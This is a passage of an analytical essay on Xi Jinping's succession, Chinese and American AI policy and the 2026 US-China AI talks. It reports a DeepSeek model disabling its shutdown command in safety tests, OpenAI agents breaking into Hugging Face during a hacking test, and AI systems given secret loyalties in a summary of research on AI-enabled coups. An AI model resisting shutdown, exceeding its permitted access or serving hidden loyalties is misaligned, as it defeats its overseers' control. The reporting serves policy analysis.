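The Central Committee held its most recent full meeting, or plenum, from 26 to 29 October 2026. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) lists 162 full members and 117 alternates as present, or 279 of the 376 people elected in 2022. The party has not necessarily punished everyone who was absent, as ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) notes. The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 leaders, the most at any single plenum since 1978, according to VOA's *China investigates Shanghai Party chief in latest blow to political elite*.

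Before the plenum, Hürriyet Daily News reported speculation that Xi might take the title of party chairman, which Mao had held. The communiqué still calls him general secretary. The plenum adopted a resolution on party discipline and scheduled the next party congress for the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74. Most observers expect him to win a fourth term there, which would keep him in power until 2032, when he will be 79.

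The purges have removed most of the top leadership of the armed forces. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Zhang Shengmin became known for investigating other officers for corruption and disloyalty. The plenum promoted him to the Politburo but filled none of the five vacant seats on the commission. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that he is the first person to join the Politburo between party congresses since 1994. Zhang Youxia, the ally whom Xi had kept on past the usual retirement age, has lost his posts and his party membership.

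The case of Chen Jining shows how little outsiders can foresee about China's leadership. Chen, an environmental scientist with a doctorate from Imperial College London, ran Shanghai, a job that Jiang and Xi had held before rising to the top. On 28 October 2026, the analyst Willy Lam, in Newtalk's *學者：中共五中全會為21大鋪路 習近平料連任3職未見接班人* (2026), described Chen as a favourite to become premier. On 24 November, five days after Chen had appeared in public, the party announced that it was investigating him for unspecified offences. Business Standard's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades* reports that four of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022, including Chen, have now come under investigation, which leaves 21 active members, the fewest since 1999.

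The activist Yang Jianli told VOA that anyone who looks like a possible successor to Xi could become a target. That may explain Chen's fall, but the party has published no evidence, and he may have been corrupt. Two of the other three were generals with no obvious prospect of leading the party. Daria Impiombato, of the research institute MERICS, notes in Último Segundo's *Queda de aliado expõe disputa pela sucessão de Xi Jinping na China* (2026) that officials under investigation used to disappear for a long time before any announcement. She thinks Xi now prefers surprise because it keeps everyone insecure.

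Analysts also mention Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier, but see no firm sign that Xi has chosen him. According to Fakti's summary of a Foreign Policy article by the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen, many observers saw Zhu Zhongming's promotion to acting mayor of Shanghai in September 2026 as evidence that Beijing was preparing him to succeed Xi. Deng is less sure, and does not expect the 2027 congress to make the successor clear. He thinks Xi will probably rule until about 2037 and will meanwhile test a group of officials born between 1967 and 1975 in difficult provincial posts.

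### Dominance without full control

Xi still cannot make everyone obey him. In a January 2026 speech, which the party journal Qiushi published on 15 October, he complained that officials fail to apply some directives or apply them wrongly, and he denounced people who proclaim their loyalty and then do as they like. In Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), Neil Thomas and two colleagues at the Asia Society Policy Institute warn against mistaking Xi's dominance for omnipotence, since the party has about 100 million members. Its disciplinary bodies punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests that Xi is trying hard to enforce his will and that disobedience is common.

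Foot-dragging by officials is an informal check, but it does not stop bad orders more reliably than good ones. If each of four tiers of government carried out only 80% of an unwelcome order, about 41% of it would reach the bottom (0.8⁴). Officials have most reason to go beyond orders that bring them money and promotion and to water down orders that hurt their interests. They would probably expand a campaign to put AI into every ministry and weaken an order to restrict profitable AI companies.

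Punishing disobedience may make officials carry out policy faster but also make them too eager to please Xi. Shirk observed that once the party's investigators began to pursue officials who were slow to carry out policy, others rushed to show enthusiasm for whatever Xi favoured. The purges may also reduce the information that reaches him. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Infobae, argue that Xi can replace the allies he has purged but not the trust he had in them, and that he risks becoming more isolated.

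### The crown-prince problem

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the crown-prince problem, in which a ruler must either name an heir, who becomes a rival, or leave a contest for power. The economist Gordon Tullock developed the idea in *Autocracy* (1987). Once everybody knows who will rule next, ambitious officials court that person, who then has the supporters and the motive to take over early. If nobody knows, officials have less reason to stay loyal to an ageing ruler, because he cannot promise them anything after his death.

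Mao turned against Liu Shaoqi, his expected successor, who died in custody in 1969. That year the party named Lin Biao as Mao's successor in its constitution. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. Jianli Yang (2026) argues in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* that Xi is in the same position as Mao, unable to neglect his succession or tolerate an identifiable successor.

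A simple calculation shows when an heir should worry a ruler. Suppose an heir expects to rule until the age of 80 if he gets the chance, and the present ruler will probably live for another ten years. Let *h* be the chance that the heir keeps his position until then, and *s* the chance that a coup today would succeed. If a failed coup costs him everything and he cares only about years in power, he should strike when

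*s* × (80 − *age*) > *h* × (80 − *age* − 10)

An heir of 60 would get 20 years in power from a successful coup and 10 from waiting to inherit, so he should attempt a coup if its chance of success is more than half his chance of inheriting. If he is 80% sure of inheriting, he needs more than a 40% chance of success. An heir of 30 would need more than 64%, because waiting takes up a smaller share of his time in power. Purges make the older heir more dangerous. If watching other favourites fall convinces him that he has only a 40% chance of inheriting, he should attempt a coup at any chance of success above 20%.

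Deng Yuwen writes that Xi wants a successor who will preserve his legacy, and that an older one would be less inclined to depart from it. But an older heir also has less time to wait for power. Xi can keep *s* very low by controlling the army and the security services himself, which may be why he can leave the succession open for so long.

### What happens where succession has rules

In *Countering Coups* (2017), Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein compared dictatorships since the Second World War and found that those with established procedures for replacing the leader faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that under such procedures some powerful people expect to gain more by waiting their turn than by plotting, which makes them harder to recruit for a coup.

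In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), Anne Meng examined the constitutions of African autocracies after independence and found that power changed hands peacefully more often where the constitution specified who should take over.

The longest record comes from monarchies. *Delivering Stability* (2014), by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, covers 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states let nobles elect the king or passed the crown to a brother, while others used primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. Rivals deposed fewer monarchs under primogeniture. An eldest son is usually much younger than his father, so he can wait for the crown, as in the calculation above. In a later study of 28 European states over 800 years, Kokkonen and Sundell looked at kings' natural deaths, which do not depend on political trouble. Civil war became much more likely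 after a king died, but the increase was smaller under primogeniture.

These findings may overstate the effect of rules, since a secure ruler is freer to write rules down and would have faced fewer coups anyway. The European study reduces this problem by using natural deaths, but the states that chose primogeniture may have differed in other ways. China's rules also failed because a leader decided to ignore a party procedure that had worked twice, and a list of constitutions would not show this.

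A contested succession need not bring down a regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. People close to a dead ruler usually have more to lose from a fight than from an awkward compromise. The Communist Party would therefore probably still govern China after Xi, but it is unclear which of his AI policies the next leader would keep.

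### What an unsettled succession could do to AI policy

A safeguard that depends on Xi's personal support could lapse when he dies or loses power. In an earlier example, a ruler with a 10% chance each year of changing his mind had a 59% chance of keeping a pause on AI development in force for five years. If he also has a 4% chance each year of dying or becoming too ill to rule, and his successor drops the pause, that chance falls to 48%. Even before he dies or loses power, officials who expect a change may stop enforcing rules that the next leader might abandon, and companies may start planning for the rules to end.

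Safeguards also depend on people below the leader. Chen promoted AI as a priority for Shanghai and presided over the opening of the World AI Conference in 2026. Thomas, writing for Bloomberg Economics, concluded that businesses can lose an influential advocate overnight, and that their relationship with him can become a reason for suspicion. A foreign scientist or government that had relied on Chen to pass on a warning about an unsafe system would have the same problem. His former colleagues might also hesitate to defend a sensible policy associated with him.

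If several people competed to succeed Xi, each would want to control the systems that read messages, track people and command weapons, or at least to keep rivals from controlling them. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons after Stalin died in March 1953, when Lavrenty Beria ran both the bomb project and the security police. His colleagues arrested him that June. Among other accusations, they said he had ordered preparations for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test without telling the rest of the leadership. The accusation came from his enemies, but it shows what they feared. The test went ahead in August without him.

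A hydrogen bomb was little help to Beria against colleagues in the same building. An AI system that could find a rival's allies or predict his movements would be more useful in a succession struggle. A contender in a hurry might switch on such a system before engineers had finished testing it, and might also remove limits on what it could do. The struggle could make loss of control of the AI more likely even if every contender feared it, because each would expect to lose to a rival if he alone was careful. The risk is greater because, if Xi died tomorrow, the only remaining member of the Central Military Commission would be a general whose experience is mainly in investigating other officers.

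Foreign governments would have to allow for all this in any agreement with China. Suppose a rival is sure that Xi would keep a ten-year AI agreement while in office, sees a 40% chance that he will leave within that time, and expects a successor to break the agreement half the time. The agreement has an 80% chance of holding, just above the 75% that the rival needed to join in an earlier example. If the rival instead expects a successor to break it two-thirds of the time, the chance falls to 73%, and the rival should not join.

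New leaders in democracies can also abandon their predecessors' commitments. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, less than three years after his predecessor had concluded it. But American elections come on known dates, and foreign governments can study what the candidates promise. They cannot know when Xi will leave office, and a potential successor who publicly proposed a different AI policy would probably lose the chance to replace him. Still, Xi may well stay in office for another ten years, longer than any American president can, so for some agreements his commitments could be more reliable than an American president's.

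### What changed when Stalin and Mao died

A leader's death can also end a policy that nobody dared to oppose while the leader was alive. Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed more than usual after autocrats died in office, sometimes for the better. The deaths of Stalin on 5 March 1953 and Mao on 9 September 1976 show which kinds of policies change.

| Policy | What the successors did | Time after the death |
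|---|---|---|
| Stalin's mass imprisonment | Released about 1.2 million prisoners | Three weeks |
| Stalin's case against a supposed plot by doctors, most of them Jewish | Dropped the case and freed the doctors | One month |
| Stalin's backing for a long war in Korea | Agreed to an armistice | Under five months |
| Stalin's support for Lysenko | Kept it until colleagues removed Khrushchev | Eleven and a half years |
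| Mao's abolition of university entrance exams | Restored the exams | Fifteen months |
| Mao's disgrace of Peng Dehuai | Restored his reputation after his death | Two years and three months |
| Mao's ban on household farming | Allowed it in poor areas, then nationally | Four to five years |

Stalin's successors moved fastest to reverse the policies that threatened them personally or that they already thought were wrong. The case against the doctors looked like the beginning of another purge, which could have reached them. Lysenko threatened none of them, and Khrushchev believed his promises about crops. A new leader's beliefs may be as mistaken as the old leader's on any question that the leadership has never openly discussed.

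China's delay had a different cause. In 1962 Mao stopped household farming contracts, which had helped some areas recover from famine. His chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, pledged to uphold whatever Mao had decided. Deng, whom Mao had purged, returned to office in 1977 and had pushed Hua aside by the end of 1978. Similar household farming returned only after Mao and then Hua had lost control of policy, a delay of about 18 years.

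Deng Xiaoping's victory makes the evidence on succession rules harder to apply. A clear rule and a loyal heir lower the risk of coups and civil war, but they also make a wrong policy more likely to outlast the leader who set it. Deng Yuwen names Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping as the kind of successor Xi wants to avoid, because both turned against what they inherited. If Xi's AI policy is sound, foreign governments should hope he finds a loyal heir. If it is badly wrong, they would be better off if someone like Deng Xiaoping won a succession contest, though nobody can guarantee that outcome.

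Waiting for a leader to die is a poor way to correct AI policy. Common forecasts have Xi leaving in 2032 or 2037, and an irreversible mistake could happen well before either date.

### AI-enabled coups

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to collect taxes and keep records. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or do the job badly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize or keep power without much help.

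Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person rather than to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might spread if those systems then helped build their successors. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, cyberattacks or weapons design, and use it against everyone else. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems more capable than those available when they wrote, and consider the danger in democracies as well as dictatorships.

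A ruler's plot against other leaders is much more likely to fail if it needs many people's help. Suppose he wants to arrest the whole Politburo, and each person whose help he needs has an independent 10% chance of refusing or warning the victims. If he needs 50 people, the plan has about a 0.5% chance of going ahead without a refusal or warning (0.9⁵⁰). If AI systems do most of the work and he needs only five people, the chance is 59%. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do. Seeing everyone else obey can keep a soldier obedient, which helps the plotter, but a few refusals can lead to enough others to defeat him.

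In China, the remaining informal checks on Xi Jinping come from officials who quietly fail to carry out his orders. No court or vote can overrule him, but he still needs about 100 million party members to carry out his policies, and he complains that many do not. An AI system could record whether each official had carried out each order, which would make quiet disobedience much harder. If AI systems did the officials' work, a mistaken order would take effect exactly as he gave it, because no official would be in a position to delay or ignore it.

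The crown-prince problem might become easier for the ruler. A coup against someone guarded by loyal machines would be unlikely to succeed, so he could name an heir without fearing him. But he could also instruct the machines to stop any successor from changing his policies, so his death would no longer give the country a chance to correct them. If Mao had been able to do this, Deng might never have returned to office.

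One objection to this argument is that the ruler would depend on a few people instead of many. Somebody has to train the systems, supply the chips and check that the software is loyal. Beria had to ask his scientists whether the first Soviet reactor was working, and a ruler who cannot read code would have to ask his engineers whom their systems obey. Those engineers could install the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe, so a cautious ruler may prefer generals he understands. This objection makes it less likely that a ruler would suddenly replace the army, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that he would automate monitoring and routine administration.

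The ruler might also lose control of the systems. A system that obeys orders in tests may not obey them once it commands soldiers or runs a police force, and the officials who might have noticed the problem would be gone. For the ruler, this is the best argument for keeping people in the chain of command, but it may not persuade him if he expects a plot soon and thinks software failure is a distant possibility.

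AI systems could themselves act as a check if their developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, along with having independent experts examine systems for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no single person controls access to the most capable ones. A legislature or court could require these measures of a government it has power over, but nobody in China could impose them on Xi, who would have to accept them voluntarily. Refusing illegal orders also offers little protection where the ruler can have the law changed, as Xi did in 2018, when the legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove presidential term limits.

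## Who decides on AI in 2026, and what they believe

Xi Jinping could order every Chinese developer to build safeguards into its AI systems tomorrow, but nobody in China could force him to. Whether he would depends on what he believes about AI. The case for letting an unchecked ruler handle an emergency also depends on the ruler's beliefs. Xi seldom talks about AI in public. Donald Trump talks about it constantly and often contradicts himself, and more people in the United States can refuse him than can refuse Xi in China.

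### What Xi has said about the danger

The Politburo holds a "collective study session" about every six weeks. An expert usually lectures, Xi speaks at the end, and the public sees only a summary from Xinhua, the state news agency. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the 25 April 2025 session was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. Xi's warnings have become more frequent and more specific since then.

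| Date | Occasion | What Xi said about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and needs monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| January 2026 | Politburo study session on future technologies | People could lose control of new technologies in general |
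| July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | People could lose control of AI |
| September 2026 | Visit to the White House | AI should always stay "under human control" |
| November 2026 | Meeting with Trump in Shenzhen | China and the United States should guard together against AI's safety risks |

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, compared the two AI sessions in a *Forum* on the 2025 meeting published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Chinese leaders had never before called the risks of AI "unprecedented", and the summary gave safety a whole paragraph instead of the usual sentence or two. But Xi did not name a specific kind of system or describe an accident, and most of the summary was about chips, software, data and putting AI to use in industry. Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech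 "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

Xi went further in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that the speech contained his first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*) specific to AI. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. Inherent risks may mean flaws in a model's design, which would bring him closer to the researchers who fear that a system could resist its makers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that the passage was prominent, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks on AI.

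According to an anonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, party officials choose the lecturer for a Politburo study session and work with him for months to fit the lecture to the leader's priorities, with as many as three rehearsals. Such a lecturer gives Xi hardly any independent judgement, so the two study sessions on AI probably did little to correct what he already believed. The same preparation makes the published summary good evidence of what Xi wants officials to think.

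Xi's attention to AI has also lagged behind events. The 2018 session took place two and a half years after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the 2025 session came almost two and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT. But the 2025 session also came about three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that impressed people worldwide, and officials need roughly that long to prepare a session. The party may have acted faster in response to a Chinese success than to a foreign one.

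### What he may mean by control

Xi may be worried about AI systems themselves. ChinaTalk notes that both professors who have briefed the Politburo on AI have taken an interest in its risks. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. Zheng Nanning, who lectured in 2025, has called AI a double-edged sword. Xi also sent a letter of high praise to Andrew Yao, a famous computer scientist who takes part in international talks on AI safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) cites an American official who thought Xi's remarks at the White House reflected growing concern within China about whether governments could contain the technology.

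Each of these clues has another explanation. Yao trained many of China's best engineers, and Xi may have been praising that work. Helen Toner of CSET observed in 2025 that Zheng's field is computer vision and pattern recognition, and that the summary did not mention AGI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She was struck by how little the party's message had changed while the technology changed so much.

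Xi may instead be thinking of political control. Arcesati explains that the Chinese word for "controllable" has long covered several ideas, including the party's authority, cybersecurity and freedom from foreign suppliers. The day before the Shanghai speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to define human control broadly, as keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI. In September, the minister of state security listed six main risks of AI, including one to the security of the political regime. An official with that worry would consider a chatbot out of control if it told users about the Tiananmen protests, even if it would shut down when an engineer asked.

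Rules made for political reasons could still help against a system that escapes its developers' control. They give the state a register of models, officials who test them and the legal power to withdraw them. But the tests focus on political questions, and a model could give every answer the party wants and still disable its own monitoring.

The third explanation is diplomacy. Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in 2025, and China founded it in Shanghai around the time of the 2026 conference. In his speech, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries. Lu argues that China's leaders treated the safety of the most general models as a remote problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to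 lead internationally has to engage with fears many other countries share. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Xi could hold all of these motives at once. Diplomacy alone does not easily explain his January warning to the Politburo, which came months before the conference. But none of his known remarks describes an AI system that deceives its operators or refuses to shut down. The speeches are good evidence that he now expects officials to deal with loss of control in some sense, but weak evidence that he fears it in the sense that worries AI safety researchers.

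### What the Chinese government has done

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the rate at which models become more capable. Within two days, the Chinese government had dismissed such calls, at the same time as the state security minister published his list of risks (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

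This refusal does not prove that Xi is unconcerned. The proposal came from the country in the lead, and a slowdown on both sides could have kept China in second place. Even a Chinese leader who feared losing control of AI might have turned it down for that reason, or asked for terms that let China catch up first.

China's support for open models is harder to reconcile with such a fear. The developer of an open model publishes the trained system for anyone to download, and can't recall it or see how people use it. If testers later find that it resists being switched off, thousands of copies may already be running. Xi nevertheless repeated China's commitment to open models in Shanghai. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he also proposed an open-source AI community at the BRICS summit in New Delhi. Kendra Schaefer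 of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Xi sees a rare chance to make the rest of the world depend on Chinese technology, because few American models of similar quality are both cheap and open.

The contradiction is less stark for two reasons. Chinese models still trail the best American ones, so releasing them may be less dangerous. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that some "can cause some real trouble". The government may also soon restrict foreigners' access to some open models. Arcesati warns that this could reflect either concern about unsafe systems or a wish to keep valuable technology from leaking abroad.

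The rules in force focus on AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register many of their services and submit to a security assessment, but systems that a company develops and uses only internally are exempt. That exemption could matter a great deal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July incident in which agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and no member of the public was using them.

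China's internet regulator also published an initiative on governing agents around the time of the Shanghai conference, where people debated whether agents should bear legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. The initiative is addressed to other governments, so it will affect Chinese companies only if binding rules follow. Schaefer expects stricter testing before release. The record so far suggests this will take time. The party promised a system for supervising AI safety in July 2024 but, according to ChinaTalk, had made little visible progress by the following spring. Two years after the promise, Lu still described the requirements on the most general models as modest.

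Chinese models have begun to cause concern. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report, describes tests by Fangcun AI, a safety company that grew out of Tsinghua University. Fangcun found that a new DeepSeek model was clearly safer than earlier ones. But in some trials, the model disabled the shutdown command and kept working when testers warned that they would shut it down and gave it no clear instructions. In October, American researchers said they had detected a fleet of agents linked to the technology company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some "unintended web-browsing behavior" and blamed tests of other companies' models.

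Chan says Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might damage their reputations. Xiaojian Li, the head of Fangcun, says DeepSeek puts much more effort into safety than before but does not announce it. This silence affects Xi as well as foreigners. If companies hide small failures from the public, officials have fewer independent reports to check the companies' claims against, and Xi has to rely on people whose careers depend on the industry's success.

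### Who else shapes Chinese policy

Chinese ministries want different things from AI. The state security ministry looks for threats to the regime, the internet regulator polices content, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promotes investment. He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of trade negotiations, leads the AI talks with the United States. Xi has the final word when they disagree, but he has many other things to decide, and most disputes never reach him. The bargaining that Lieberthal and Oksenberg found in energy policy in the 1980s probably continues among the ministries.

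Scientists have some influence over the words Xi uses, but that does not necessarily mean they change his mind. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has lectured at three study sessions, was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good". In April 2025, Xi called AI an "international public good". ChinaTalk thinks Xi's phrase may have come from the report but lost its original meaning. Xue meant that preventing accidents benefits everyone, whereas Xi was talking about spreading the benefits of AI, including to poorer countries.

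Companies matter because the Chinese government relies on them for AI breakthroughs. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in 2025 that the government gives strong support but leaves invention largely to the market, and that it cares more about putting AI to use than about a race to AGI. Some companies choose to reduce their models' hacking abilities. Others in the industry say that Chinese AI is not yet sophisticated enough for anyone to fear it going rogue.

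Xi has tried once in public to restrain enthusiasm for AI. In July 2025, he asked a national meeting on cities whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. At the end of August, an official of the planning agency promised to prevent disorderly competition and encouraged provinces to build on their local strengths. That same week, however, the State Council published an "AI Plus" plan that set targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Provincial governors therefore had numerical targets for AI adoption but only a general caution about restraint.

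There is little public evidence that provinces cut back. Probably few did, because AI projects bring investment and a chance of promotion, and no governor can be sure that Xi meant his province. Xi's remarks therefore probably reinforce policy more than they restrain it. His calls for growth come with targets and money, while most of his calls for caution have yet to become law. Still, the extra attention to safety gives Chinese researchers political cover to study loss of control, which may matter if the systems become more dangerous.

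### What Trump believes

Trump has said far more about AI, and his statements are far less consistent. In September 2026, he called Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump told the audience that AI "will not be taking over the rest of the world" and that the whole thing was a hoax, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 13 September, he dismissed Amodei's proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", but allowed that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). At about the same time, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

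By 24 September, the Department of Justice was the guardrail on AI. Two days later, Trump compared fears about AI to global warming and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, both of which he calls hoaxes. On 8 November, after his party lost the midterm elections, he told CBS that he did not mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them. On 19 November, he told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

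All of this reflects Trump's belief that the United States is ahead, that China will build whatever America does not, and that anything that loses America its lead is worse than the risk from AI. Ross Douthat, interviewing him on CBS, told him that some heads of AI companies put the chance of human extinction at 10%. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump answered that the danger was less real than people say and that the government could manage it.

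He told CBS that China has no guardrails, except that "whatever President Xi says goes", and added that his own word was strong but not quite at that level. In fact, China had detailed rules on AI years before he said this, whatever their gaps. A president who believes that a rival has no rules will see little point in adopting rules to match. Because he conducts negotiations with Beijing personally, his belief can affect them even if nobody agrees with him.

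The renaming of AI is a small, harmless example of amplification, and it shows that officials whose jobs depend on a president quickly adopt his words in a democracy too. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and decided to call AI "super intelligence". Within weeks, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and VOA, the U.S. government's broadcaster, was writing about "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)". The Chinese government, over which Trump has no authority, kept the ordinary name in its version of the announcement.

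### What remains of the American checks

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Any of the companies can leave and a president can ignore it, so it adds no veto point. Its auditors could still reveal information that the companies would have kept private, if the companies let them publish.

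The Department of Justice is also a weak safeguard against loss of control of AI. Prosecutors act after someone has broken a law, and American law does not forbid most of the decisions that could lead to it. The president appoints the attorney general. Trump told CBS that he had advised the head of one large AI company, whom he did not name, to get ready for prison. A threat like that might make executives more careful about safety, or it might only make them avoid offending the president.

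In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directs the same department to challenge state AI laws in court and asks his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which stands unless the government persuades a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Judges can therefore rule against Trump on AI, as South Africa's judges ruled against Mbeki on nevirapine, though their rulings will constrain him only if he obeys them.

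Some states have passed their own laws on the most advanced AI models. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly require disclosure, and their fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue, so they would not stop a determined company from releasing a model recklessly. But they do force companies to report serious incidents to someone other than the White House.

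Congress has so far not passed a law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, although his party held the majority. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. From January, they can hold hearings, summon witnesses and block any federal law that would override state ones. They cannot impose strict national rules alone, because Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

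American checks and balances therefore make it hard for Trump to abolish existing limits and equally hard for anyone else to create new ones. Because American companies may generally train a model unless a law forbids it, most dangerous projects can go ahead. A president who came to fear AI could use emergency powers to intervene, but companies would challenge him in the same courts that now restrain his attack on state laws.

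Trump's officials also push him toward different policies. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, favours caution, and the Los Angeles Times credits him with the modest, voluntary safeguards that have shaped recent policy. He has complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales of some Nvidia chips to China. Trump put off tougher limits before his trip to Shenzhen. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes him as saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." The Commerce Department nevertheless tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres three days before he met Xi.

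Trump calls the danger of AI a hoax and Xi calls for vigilance against it, yet both refused to slow down in September 2026, as people who stress rivalry between states would expect. The speed of AI development may depend less on the two men's beliefs than on each seeing the other's companies advance. Their choices differ more where the rivalry doesn't clearly favor one option. China tests chatbots for political content and promotes open models as national policy, while Trump is trying to remove US state laws on AI.

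### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Shortly before the September meeting, their governments held a first dialogue on AI in New York, led by Bessent and He Lifeng. The presidents then agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which agree on these points. The governments scheduled the second dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

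An incident channel could be useful if an AI system escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other. Without one, each government might mistake the attack for a deliberate one. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cautioned before the summit that a hotline's value would depend on who staffs it and how much each government cares about it. Someone also has to make the call. A Chinese company afraid for its reputation may not tell its own government in time, and an official may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to Washington before Xi approves.

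China's commerce ministry confirmed that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. This means powerful officials pay attention to it, but either side can also withhold cooperation on AI safety to gain leverage in a dispute over soybeans or rare earths. Trump does not want the cooperation to go far. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he said the day after the agreement, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot."

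Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which decisions the agreement covers or how anyone would check compliance. The agreement does not bind officers in either country, since there is no text to show them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

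Both presidents are relying heavily on their personal relationship. According to CNA, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump has to leave office in January 2029, and with purges thinning the Chinese leadership and a party congress due in 2027, nobody can say who will be able to keep Xi's commitments after him. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen, who thinks Xi's goal in these summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If so, AI safety may suit Xi as a subject because he can discuss it at length without making concessions.

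### Founders who cannot lose a vote

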